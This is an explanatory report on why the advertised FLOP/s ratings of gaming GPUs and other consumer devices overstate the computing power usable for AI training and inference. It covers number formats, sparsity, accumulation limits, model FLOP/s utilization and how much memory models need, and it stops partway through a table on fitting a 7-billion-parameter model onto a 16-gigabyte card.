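# Why the rated FLOP/s of consumer devices overstates the computing power usable for AI

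## How computing power is rated and what AI work needs from a chip

Manufacturers rate the computing power of graphics cards, games consoles, laptops and phones in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion of these operations per second. Multiplying a card's rating by the number of such cards in people's homes overstates the computing power usable for AI, even though AI runs almost entirely on additions and multiplications.

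The combined rating of consumer devices is large, even compared with the world's AI chips. Those chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. The H100 is a data-center chip from Nvidia, the dominant maker of both gaming and AI processors. If a gaming card had a tenth of an H100's rating, 200 million of them would equal that whole stock on paper. Electricity use gives a similar impression. Zuhair's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* reports that Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, said the players of one game use up to 30 gigawatts of computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts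 in January 2026. Power use is a poor measure of computing power, since an old console draws electricity but does little arithmetic with it. Adding up FLOP/s ratings is also misleading, for less obvious reasons.

Little of the hardware in these totals could take over the work of an AI data center, but some of it can do smaller AI jobs. *Puro-2B* (2026), for example, describes a small language model trained on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, within a budget of $5,090. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the rated computing power is usable, and for which work. This applies to both sides, because the H100s do not reach their ratings either.

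### What a GPU consists of, and where its rating comes from

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Games need this for pixels, and neural networks need it for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's chips as a collection of "streaming multiprocessors", each containing many small arithmetic units. The general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, can each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which counts as two operations. Since 2017 Nvidia has put Tensor Cores next to them, which multiply whole blocks of numbers and add up the results. A first-generation Tensor Core took in 4×4 matrices and did 64 multiply-and-adds per cycle.

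The arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them. A small amount of memory sits on the chip itself, and a much larger amount (the VRAM) sits beside it on the card. Gaming cards use a cheaper type of memory than the top data-center chips do, with a narrower connection to the processor. PCIe, the standard link, connects the card to the rest of the computer, and data-center chips also have NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between chips. The FLOP/s rating doesn't account for memory or these links. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

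The rating, or peak throughput, is the product of three numbers: how many multiprocessors the chip has, how many operations each can do per cycle, and how many cycles there are in a second. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, an Nvidia study, work it out for the H100:

132 multiprocessors × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989 TFLOP/s

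That matches Nvidia's published figure for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the chip does twice as many operations per cycle, so the rating doubles to 1,978 TFLOP/s. The figure of 4,096 operations per cycle is for the Tensor Cores. The H100's CUDA cores do 256 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, a sixteenth as many, and a program whose work can't be expressed as matrix multiplication can use only the CUDA cores.

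A chip's peak rating is calculated from its specifications rather than measured, and the calculation uses the highest clock speed the chip can reach. Pedersen and colleagues ran one large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, which is about as favorable a task as exists, and recorded its clock speed. The speed ranged from roughly 1.2 to 1.56 GHz and averaged 1.35 GHz, because the chip slows itself to stay within its power and heat limits. At that average speed, the calculated peak falls to about 730 TFLOP/s, a quarter below the rating, even before counting any time the arithmetic units spend waiting for data.

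### How many operations a model needs

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for multiplying them by numbers that represent text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training means adjusting the parameters using a lot of example text. Inference means using the trained model, for instance to answer a question.

In inference, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the rule of thumb of 2 operations per parameter per token. Training starts with the same pass through the model, then adds a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations, which brings the total to 6 operations per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this derivation and adds a second term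 for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. That term grows with the length of the text but is often small enough to leave out. In the training run behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it was about 2% of the total.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so operations per token are estimated from the active parameters alone. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, all of which must be held in memory, but it uses only 37 billion of them per token. Training it therefore takes about 220 billion operations per token, compared with over 4 trillion for a model of the same size that used all its parameters.

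For example, training a modest model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²², operations under this rule. One H100 running continuously at its 16-bit peak would need about a year and a half.

How close a chip comes to its peak FLOP/s depends heavily on batch size, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes together. The chip must fetch each parameter from memory before using it, and the fetch takes just as long whether the parameter is then used for one token or a thousand. A chatbot serving a single user generates its answer one token at a time, so the chip performs only two operations for each parameter it fetches. In training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 with batches of 8,192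 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 34 million tokens per parameter update. Bigger batches keep the arithmetic units busier but require more memory for intermediate results and more traffic between chips.

### Why a large model needs many chips

Speed is one reason to use many chips, since it turns years of training into weeks. Memory is the harder constraint. Nvidia's Megatron Core engineers add up what training Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, has to keep at hand:

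| What the memory holds | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 810 |
| Gradients (the correction computed for each parameter) | 1,620 |
| The optimizer's running records for each parameter | 4,860 |
| Intermediate results for the text in progress | 5,575 |
| Total | about 12,865 |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than 160 of them just to hold all this. Inference needs much less memory, but the 810 gigabytes of parameters alone would still require eleven.

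Engineers can split the work by giving each chip different text, different layers of the model, different slices of each matrix, or different experts. Each method takes extra time because chips exchange results, wait for each other, and work on smaller matrices that suit the Tensor Cores less well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts communication at 10–15% on 64 GPUs for one common method, and the idle time from dividing the layers into four stages at 15–25%. For DeepSeek-V3, whose experts sit on several servers, the Megatron Core engineers found that exchanging tokens could take up to 60% of training time without optimization.

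Data centers use expensive wiring to move data quickly between chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, eight to a server. Within a server, NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes per second. Between servers, the cluster uses InfiniBand, a fast data-center network, with eight ports of 400 gigabits per second on each server. Even so, all the servers must combine their gradients in every training step, so one slow server delays the whole job.

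### Model FLOP/s utilization

The usual measure of what remains after all this is model FLOP/s utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

The numerator includes only operations that the model itself needs. If a chip computes something twice to save memory, the second time does not count. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, reports that its largest model, with about 6 billion parameters, processed 45,000 tokens per second in training on four H100s. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The four chips have a combined peak of 3.96 × 10¹⁵, so the MFU is about 41%, close to the 41.8% in the report.

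Recent training runs range widely, and mostly below that:

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | B300 | 21% in steady running, 18% with warm-up after restarts |
| *Neurograf v1*, five models | 4 H100 | 12% to about 51% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% on average |
| Megatron Core test, Qwen3-235B, 16-bit | 256 H100 | 32% |
| Megatron Core test, DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 1,024 H100 | 19% |
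| Megatron Core test, DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit | 256 GB200 | 34% |
| Megatron Core test, DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 256 GB200 | 21% |

The Megatron Core rows are Nvidia's measured rates divided by the chips' ratings. Nvidia's engineers tuned these tests and forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, so an everyday run of the same models would probably reach a smaller share of the rating. The 8-bit rows slightly understate the share reached, since parts of those runs still use 16-bit numbers. Even so, going from 16 to 8 bits on the GB200 doubled the rating but raised the measured speed by only 22%.

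*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 40%, and Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as the healthy range. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its own large clusters over two weeks, the average was about 20% among the roughly one-fifth of workloads that reported an MFU. Some of the waste was accidental. In one job on 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging setting on, and utilization rose 2.5-fold once the team removed it.

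The number of chips explains only part of the variation. In the 608 jobs, those on 5,888 GPUs averaged 14%, but those on 1,024 averaged 35%, better than the ones on eight. The model matters too. Neurograf's 12% is for its smallest model, with 160 million parameters, and its middle sizes did best. Mixture-of-experts models spend less of their running time on matrix multiplication, the one thing Tensor Cores are good at. It takes up less than half of the running time for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, compared with about 70% for Llama-405B, which isn't one.

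A high reported MFU may be wrong. One of the 608 jobs had a reported MFU of 54%, which would have made it one of the best in the fleet. The software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design, and the corrected figure was 18%.

Anyone who pays for chips needs to know how much rated computing power a run uses up. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calculates this by dividing the operations a model needs by the MFU. At an MFU of 20%, every useful operation uses up five rated ones, and the 8-billion-parameter example above takes one H100 more than seven years instead of one and a half. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) already gave 20–70% as the range for training, and several of the recent large runs are at the bottom of that range.

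So a low percentage does not by itself count against gaming cards. A card that used a quarter of its rated FLOP/s for training would match the average job in Pedersen and colleagues' sample. Ratings are an inconsistent guide among data-center chips too. The figure of 20 million H100s in the opening comparison is a sum of peak rates, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls an imperfect proxy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when rated computing power grew 2.6-fold.

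Consumer hardware falls further short of its rating than data-center hardware does, for three kinds of reasons. Within a single card, the advertised figure can include operations that AI software cannot use, the model may not fit in the memory, and the memory may be too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy. Between cards, the only connection is PCIe inside a home computer and the internet between homes. The third kind involves time, power and permission. Owners turn their machines off or play games on them, household wiring and cooling limit how much power the machines can use, and some licences and locked devices rule out AI work altogether. MFU leaves out most of this third kind because it covers only the hours when a job is running.

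## What the advertised figure counts

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its RTX 50 series, at 3,352 "AI TOPS", short for trillions of operations per second. That number is on Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page. Someone who wants to train a language model in the ordinary way, with 16-bit numbers, gets a peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s from the same card. Both figures appear in the specifications that Nvidia published for the RTX 50 series, and the factor of 16 between them comes from four halvings:

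| What the figure counts | RTX 5090, trillions per second | Change from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers (FP4), sparse | 3,352 | (the advertised figure) |
| FP4, dense | 1,676 | Skipped operations no longer count |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8), 16-bit accumulation | 838 | Longer numbers |
| FP8, 32-bit accumulation | 419 | More precise running totals |
| 16-bit numbers (BF16), 32-bit accumulation | 209.5 | Longer numbers again |

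All five lines are based on 170 multiprocessors running at 2.407 GHz. They differ only in the number of operations per multiprocessor per cycle, which is 8,192 in the first line and 512 in the last. An H100 multiprocessor does 4,096 in 16-bit arithmetic, eight times as many as a multiprocessor on the gaming card.

### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and digits. BF16, the usual format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 digit bits, which gives it a wide range but only two or three decimal digits of precision. The most common FP8 format has 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, so it can represent only zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives. Software makes FP4 usable by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less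 data movement, and chip designers usually aim to double the FLOP/s each time the length halves.

The format behind "AI TOPS" has also changed. The headline figure for the previous top card, the RTX 4090, was 1,321 and counted FP8 operations. The newer card's figure of 3,352 is 2.5 times as high, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compares the two cards in the same format and finds an increase of 27%.

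### Sparse ratings

The first halving removes multiplications that the chip doesn't perform. If a weight is zero, its product is zero and the chip can skip the multiplication. Nvidia's Tensor Cores can do this when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, typically two in every four consecutive weights. The sparse rating includes the skipped operations, which doubles the figure.

The hardware feature works. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) is one of several tests of it.

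*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* reports 178.9 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit multiplication on an RTX 4090 and 356.0 for sparse. With the same type of instruction, sparsity made the H800, a data-center chip closely related to the H100, only 1.42 times as fast on average. Suitable models are usually unavailable because ordinary training produces weights that are almost never exactly zero. Developers have to set half of them to zero in the required pattern and then recover the lost accuracy. Nvidia quotes sparse ratings for its data-center chips too, so a fair comparison between consumer and data-center chips uses the dense figure for both.

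### Accumulation precision

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The chip keeps a running total, and the format of that total is called the accumulation precision. In a short format, a small product can be lost to rounding when the chip adds it to a large total. In FP16, the standard 16-bit format, adding 1 to a total of 2,048 leaves it at 2,048, no matter how many times the chip repeats the addition. Training software therefore normally keeps its totals in 32 bits, which is the only option Nvidia lists for BF16.

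GeForce cards run at half speed in this mode, except in FP4. The circuits themselves are capable of more, as Nvidia's professional cards show. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090, called GB202, and Nvidia's specifications for it give the same FP8 and FP16 rates for both kinds of accumulation. Earlier generations follow the same pattern:

| Chip | Gaming card | BF16 TFLOP/s | Professional card | BF16 TFLOP/s |
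|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA102 | RTX 3090 | 71.2 | RTX A6000 | 154.8 |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 | 165.2 | RTX 6000 Ada | 364 |
| GB202 | RTX 5090 | 209.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 |

The RTX PRO 6000 has 188 active multiprocessors to the gaming card's 170, and a 9% higher boost clock. These differences account for a factor of 1.2, and the accumulation limit accounts for the remaining factor of 2. In FP4, where the limit doesn't apply, the professional card's rating is only 1.2 times as high. *Puro-2B* describes the gaming card's Tensor Cores as "artificially limited", which seems fair.

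*Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* had already found the same halving in 2022 on the RTX 3070 Ti, but not on the A100, the data-center chip of that generation.

"32-bit accumulation" means different things on different chips. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) determined how many bits the hardware keeps when it adds up FP8 products. The H100 and the RTX 40 generation keep 13 bits after the binary point, while the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 keep 25. The RTX 5090 shares the RTX PRO 6000's chip design and probably its arithmetic. If so, it adds FP8 products more accurately than the H100, although it is rated at only 419 TFLOP/s in FP8 and the H100 at 1,979.

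### Clock speed and measured rates

Nvidia calculates all these peaks at the boost clock. At its lower guaranteed base clock of 2.01 GHz, the RTX 5090 would reach 175 TFLOP/s in BF16 instead of 209.5. But gaming cards can run faster than their official boost clock. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists an observed maximum of 2.91 GHz for the RTX 5090, which would give about 253 TFLOP/s.

Microbenchmarks, which time one operation in isolation, show that the cards really can reach their dense ratings:

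| Card and operation | Rated TFLOP/s | Measured TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, FP16 with 16-bit accumulation | 330.3 | 357.6 |
| RTX 4090, FP16 with 32-bit accumulation | 165.2 | 178.9 |
| RTX 5080, FP8 matrix multiplication | 225.1 | 233 |
| RTX 5090, BF16 attention | 209.5 | 203.6 |

The RTX 4090 exceeded its rated FLOP/s in tests because it ran at 2.71 GHz rather than the official 2.52 GHz. The tests repeat a single instruction for a very short time, so they are weak evidence of the speed a card can sustain for hours.

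The RTX 5080 result comes from Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025), *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*. They multiplied two FP8 matrices of 8,192 rows and columns, which takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion, operations. The card took 4.71 milliseconds, a rate of 233 TFLOP/s. (Their table prints 0.233, a unit error.) An H100 reached 887 TFLOP/s in the same test, and they suggest that software or memory limited the RTX 5080. The accumulation limit is a simpler explanation, because the RTX 5080 is rated at 450.2 TFLOP/s with 16-bit accumulation but 225.1 with 32-bit, and the measured rate is slightly above the second figure. With matrices of 1,024 rows and columns, the RTX 5080's rate dropped to 134 TFLOP/s.

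The attention figure is 97% of the BF16 peak. It comes from *Writing Speed-of-Light Flash Attention for 5090 in CUDA C++* by the programmer gau-nernst, as quoted in Keenable's *On SM120, cuDNN-backed SDPA is the encoder default*.

Data-center chips often fall further short of their ratings. The H800 levelled off near 600 TFLOP/s in large FP16 multiplications, about 79% of its rating. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) measured Nvidia's B300 at 48% to 52% of its FP4 peak with Nvidia's own software library, although that peak was inferred from the rating of a whole rack.

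Whole training runs on a single gaming card can also come close to the BF16 rating. *Quartet II* (2026) reports 92% MFU for a model of 1.1 billion parameters on one RTX 5090, far above the data-center runs in the previous section. The small scale partly explains this, since a single card never has to wait for another. The accumulation limit probably helps too, because slower arithmetic units are easier to keep supplied with data. The RTX PRO 6000 has 2.4 times the 5090's BF16 rating but the same memory bandwidth.

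For the same reason, the limit may reduce speed less in practice than the ratings suggest. In *LLMQ*, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) trained models on four RTX 4090s and on four L40S cards, a professional model of the same generation. Their utilization figures imply that the L40S has about 2.2 times the FP8 peak of the 4090. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the L40S cards were only 27% faster, at 21,000 tokens per second against 16,500. Schultheis and Alistarh think that heat or power limits slowed the professional cards, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation, but it does show that rated peaks can be a poor predictor of relative speed.

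### How much of the low-precision rate is usable

Counting only BF16 FLOP/s would be too strict, since developers also train in FP8 and run models in FP4. In a test by Schultheis and Alistarh, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 on 10 billion tokens had almost the same learning curve as one trained in BF16. *Puro-2B* used FP8 throughout its much longer run on RTX 5090s.

Training in FP4 is newer but no longer just experimental. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes stable FP4 training on up to 25 trillion tokens. The loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1% of the BF16 result for the smaller of two models and within 0.6% for the larger. This takes extra steps. Nvidia's 2025 recipe, one of those compared in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), rounds the gradients randomly so that errors cancel out, mixes values together to spread out extreme ones, and keeps selected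 layers in a longer format. These runs used data-center hardware, but the RTX 50 cards support the same 4-bit arithmetic.

The gains in speed are real, and much smaller than the ratings suggest:

| Task | Change of format | Gain in dense rating | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model, RTX 4090 | BF16 to FP8 | 2× | 1.6× |
| Generating images, RTX 5090 | BF16 to FP8 | 2× | 1.7× |
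| Generating images, RTX 5090 | BF16 to FP4 | 8× | 2.9× |
| Training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, RTX 5090 | BF16 to FP4 | 8× | 1.85× |

The first row is from Schultheis and Alistarh, and the last is from *Quartet II*. The image results are for the FLUX.1-dev model and come from slides NVIDIA (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference.

The gap exists mainly because only the matrix multiplications get faster. Converting numbers to the short format takes extra time, and other steps stay in 16 or 32 bits. In the FP4 run of *Quartet II*, about 60% of the time went on operations that the 4-bit recipe didn't change. Even if the remaining 40% had taken no time, the card would have been only about three times as fast as in BF16. It processed 52,000 tokens per second, which amounts to roughly 350 trillion useful operations per second, or a tenth of the advertised 3,352 trillion. That fraction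 should rise with larger models, which spend more time on matrix multiplication relative to other steps.

Single steps can gain more from short formats. On an RTX 5090, *SageAttention3* (2025) runs the attention step in FP4 five times as fast as FlashAttention2, a standard 16-bit program, with no visible loss of quality in the generated text, images and video. Short formats are also hard to turn into speed on data-center chips, as the GB200 tests in the previous section showed.

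### Counting in H100-equivalents

Anyone adding up the world's computing power has to pick one of these figures. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations, "FP8 or INT8", by that of an H100. INT8 is a format for 8-bit whole numbers. For the H100 both formats give 1,979, but for a GeForce card they differ, because the accumulation limit affects FP8 and not INT8. The possible results for one RTX 5090 are:

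| Figure for the RTX 5090 | Divided by 1,979 |
|---|---|
| FP8 with 32-bit accumulation (419) | 0.21 |
| INT8, or FP8 with 16-bit accumulation (838) | 0.42 |
| Advertised figure (3,352) | 1.7 |

Matching the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in May 2026 would take about 94 million RTX 5090s by the first method and 12 million by the last. The last method is wrong because it compares sparse 4-bit operations with dense 8-bit ones. For training, 0.21 is the better ratio, and the two chips' BF16 ratings give the same result. A ratio of 0.42 is defensible for running models that tolerate whole-number arithmetic or less precise totals.

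Another convention multiplies the peak rate by the number of bits in the format, to put different formats on one scale. Epoch AI uses this measure, called Total Processing Performance, when it compares chips by price. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts only chips that score at least 4,000 and also meet a minimum score per unit of chip area. The H100 scores about 15,800. In BF16, the RTX 5090 scores 209.5 × 16, or 3,352, which happens to equal its advertised figure and is below the 4,000 threshold. In dense FP4, it scores 1,676 × 4, or 6,704, which is above the threshold. The choice of format can therefore determine whether the most powerful gaming cards are counted.

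### Laptops, phones and consoles

The laptop RTX 5090 shares its name with a desktop card but has fewer than half as many CUDA cores. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* puts the laptop version's sparse FP4 peak at 1,400 to 1,800 TFLOP/s, depending on the laptop's power limit. Many laptops and phones also contain a neural processor, a small unit for running AI models at low power. Makers usually rate these in 8-bit integer operations. Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion per second for the laptops it brands as Copilot+ PCs, which is about 0.02 H100-equivalents if the figure is dense. That rate is meant for running trained models. Training involves gradients that vary enormously in size, and evenly spaced integers represent them badly.

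Console ratings understate a console's computing power relative to a graphics card's. Sony's figure of about 10.3 TFLOP/s for the PlayStation 5 counts 32-bit operations on general-purpose units, and the console has no equivalent of Tensor Cores. The RTX 5090's advertised figure of 3,352 is more than 300 times as high, but in the same 32-bit arithmetic the card is rated at 104.8, about ten times the console's figure.

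## Memory capacity: which models fit on a consumer card

A chip can reach its rated speed only on a model that fits in its memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so a 60-gigabyte model fits on the H100 but not on the RTX 5090. Without some workaround, the RTX 5090's usable throughput on that model is zero. This is true even though the RTX 5090 has more memory relative to its speed (the H100 has 2.5 times the memory but 4.7 times the rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic), because a model needs the same amount of memory on a slow chip as on a fast one.

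### What training keeps in memory

For every parameter, training software stores the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimizer's records. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each parameter's past gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the parameter. Most software also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of the parameters, because the updates are tiny and BF16 has so few digits that a change of 0.1% would be lost to rounding.

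| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, BF16 | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, BF16 | 2 | 14 GB |
| Average of past gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of their squares, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Master copy, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The memory needed per parameter varies between training programs. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, leave out the master copy and arrive at a minimum of 12 bytes per parameter. The figures for Llama-405B in the first section come to 18 bytes, because the gradients there also take 32 bits.

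At 16 bytes per parameter, an RTX 5090 can hold at most 2 billion parameters and an H100 at most 5 billion, and that leaves no room for activations. A model with 7 billion parameters would fill three and a half RTX 5090s.

Activations are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs again. They take up more memory the more text the chip processes at once. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model whose parameters anyone can download, has 28 layers, and one step in each produces three lists of 18,944 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, these lists alone take up 3.2 megabytes per token across all layers, or 26 gigabytes for a batch of 8,192 tokens. A smaller batch needs less memory but uses the chip less fully.

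### What running a trained model needs

Inference needs memory only for the parameters and a cache, while training also needs it for gradients and optimizer state. Seven billion parameters take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each plus a little for the scale factors. A gaming card may therefore have ample memory to run a model that is far too large to train on it.

The cache is there to avoid repeated work. To produce the next token, the model relates it to every earlier one, and processing all of those again each time would be very slow. The software instead stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for each earlier token in each layer:

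cache size = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number × tokens

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and 1,024 numbers per list, so its cache takes 262 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. For a text of 32,768 tokens, about the length of a short novel, the cache is 8.6 gigabytes. With 16 gigabytes of 4-bit parameters, the total is 24.6 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 5090 but slightly exceeds the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090.

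Every conversation has its own cache, so ten of this length would need 86 gigabytes. A company that serves a chatbot combines many users' requests into one batch to use its chips efficiently. A gaming card with just enough memory for the model has no room for the caches of such a batch, even if enough users were available to fill the batch.

The largest downloadable models don't fit in the memory of any single card. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, needs all 685 billion of its parameters in memory because each token may use different ones.

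| Model and format | Parameters take up | RTX 5090s needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4-bit | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 4-bit | 60 GB | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 343 GB | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 685 GB | 22 | 9 |

The counts cover only the parameters. Two RTX 5090s holding OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B would have only 4 gigabytes left for its cache.

### How much memory gaming PCs have

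Few people own an RTX 5090. The best public evidence on which cards people own is the monthly survey by Valve, which runs the game store Steam. The July 2026 shares below come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, and the November shares come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The last two columns show the largest model that fits in each memory size, at 16 bytes per parameter for training and half a byte for running, with no memory set aside for activations or the cache.

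| VRAM | July 2026 | November 2026 | Largest model to train | Largest model to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 25.3% | 35.0% | 0.5 billion | 16 billion |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.75 billion | 24 billion |
| 16 GB | 25.9% | 17–18% | 1 billion | 32 billion |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.5 billion | 48 billion |

PC owners did not replace their cards on that scale in four months. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* points out that most of the change came in November, when the 16-gigabyte share fell by more than 9 points, and that Steam's list of card models shows no such shift. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. Tom's Hardware reported that Valve had admitted earlier in the year to misstating the memory of some cards.

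The July figures also have problems. HotHardware doubts that 16 gigabytes had really become the most common size, since older and cheaper cards dominate the list of models. The most popular card that month, the RTX 3060, has 12 gigabytes. According to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs*, the share of PCs with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory grew by half a percentage point in July. No GeForce card has that much, so these PCs probably have built-in graphics that use part of the main memory, which is much slower than a graphics card's own memory.

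In both months, the typical gaming PC had much less graphics memory than the flagship. TechRadar puts the share with 16 gigabytes or more at 36% in July, even with the generous count. Subtracting the 16- and 24-gigabyte cards leaves about 5% for all other sizes above 16 gigabytes, including the RTX 5090's 32. The survey covers only people who play games on Steam and agreed to take part, and an average office computer or cheap laptop has less graphics memory than their PCs.

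A shortage of memory chips, caused largely by demand from AI data centers, has made it more expensive to get a card with more memory. Club386 reports that the shortage raised graphics card prices in 2026, particularly for cards with more than 8 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware reported rumors that Nvidia would stop supplying memory with its chips, leaving card makers to find their own. Judd adds that Nvidia has apparently canceled the "Super" versions of the RTX 50 cards and may delay the next generation. Leaks had suggested that the Super cards would have more memory, so the cancellation would keep the current sizes on sale for longer.

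It is hard to tell how much the shortage has held back the installed base, though its effect on prices is clearer. The reported share of 16-gigabyte cards rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to 25.9% in July 2026, during the shortage, but the survey's measurement problems could account for much of that rise.

### Making a larger model fit

Software can get around the limits in the table by running slower, using more main memory or lowering precision. Recomputation reduces the memory needed for activations. The program stores only one short list of numbers for each token at each layer, then repeats the layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers, so a batch of 8,192 tokens needs 1.6 gigabytes of stored activations instead of more than 26. The extra forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. MFU doesn't count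 the repeated operations, so when a program recomputes everything, the speed used to calculate MFU is at most 75% of the speed the chip actually reaches.

Offloading keeps part of the data in the computer's main memory and copies it to the card when needed. The copying doesn't have to slow the computation, because the card can compute one layer while the next is being copied. This works if the batch is large enough for the arithmetic to take at least as long as the copying. Copying the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model in 8 bits takes about 0.27 seconds at 26 gigabytes per second, the rate Yuan and colleagues give for a good PCIe connection. An RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card, needs at least 0.15 milliseconds for one token's forward pass, so the arithmetic takes as long as the copying when the batch has about 1,800 tokens. An RTX 4090 is three and a half times as fast and needs more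 than 6,000 tokens.

Offloading helps chatbots much less. A single conversation produces one token per pass, so if all the parameters are in main memory, each token takes 0.27 seconds, and the card does arithmetic for far less than 1% of that time.

Sharding divides the stored data among several cards. Four RTX 4090s have 96 gigabytes of memory between them, but they have to exchange parameters and gradients, which is slow on gaming cards.

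Values stored in shorter formats take proportionally less memory. Storing Adam's two averages in 16 bits instead of 32 saves 4 bytes per parameter, and some optimizers use only 8 bits. Random rounding, as in Nvidia's FP4 recipe, keeps the rounding errors from accumulating. But Schultheis and Alistarh found that training with FP8 arithmetic can take more memory than with BF16, because it needs space for converted and rearranged copies of the matrices.

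People who only want to adapt an existing model can also freeze its parameters and train a small number of added ones. The card then stores gradients and optimizer records only for the added parameters. This limits how much the model can change, and it doesn't help with training a model from scratch.

### A 7-billion-parameter model on a 16-gigabyte card

Schultheis and Alistarh combined most of these remedies in LLMQ, their training program for gaming cards. They describe how the model size grew on an RTX 5060 Ti with 16 gigabytes as they added one measure after another:

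| Measure added | Model that fits | Sequences processed at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 billion parameters | 6 |
| Recomputation, and optimizer records in 16 bits | 1.5 billion | 2 |
| Optimizer records in main memory | 1.5 billion | 12 |
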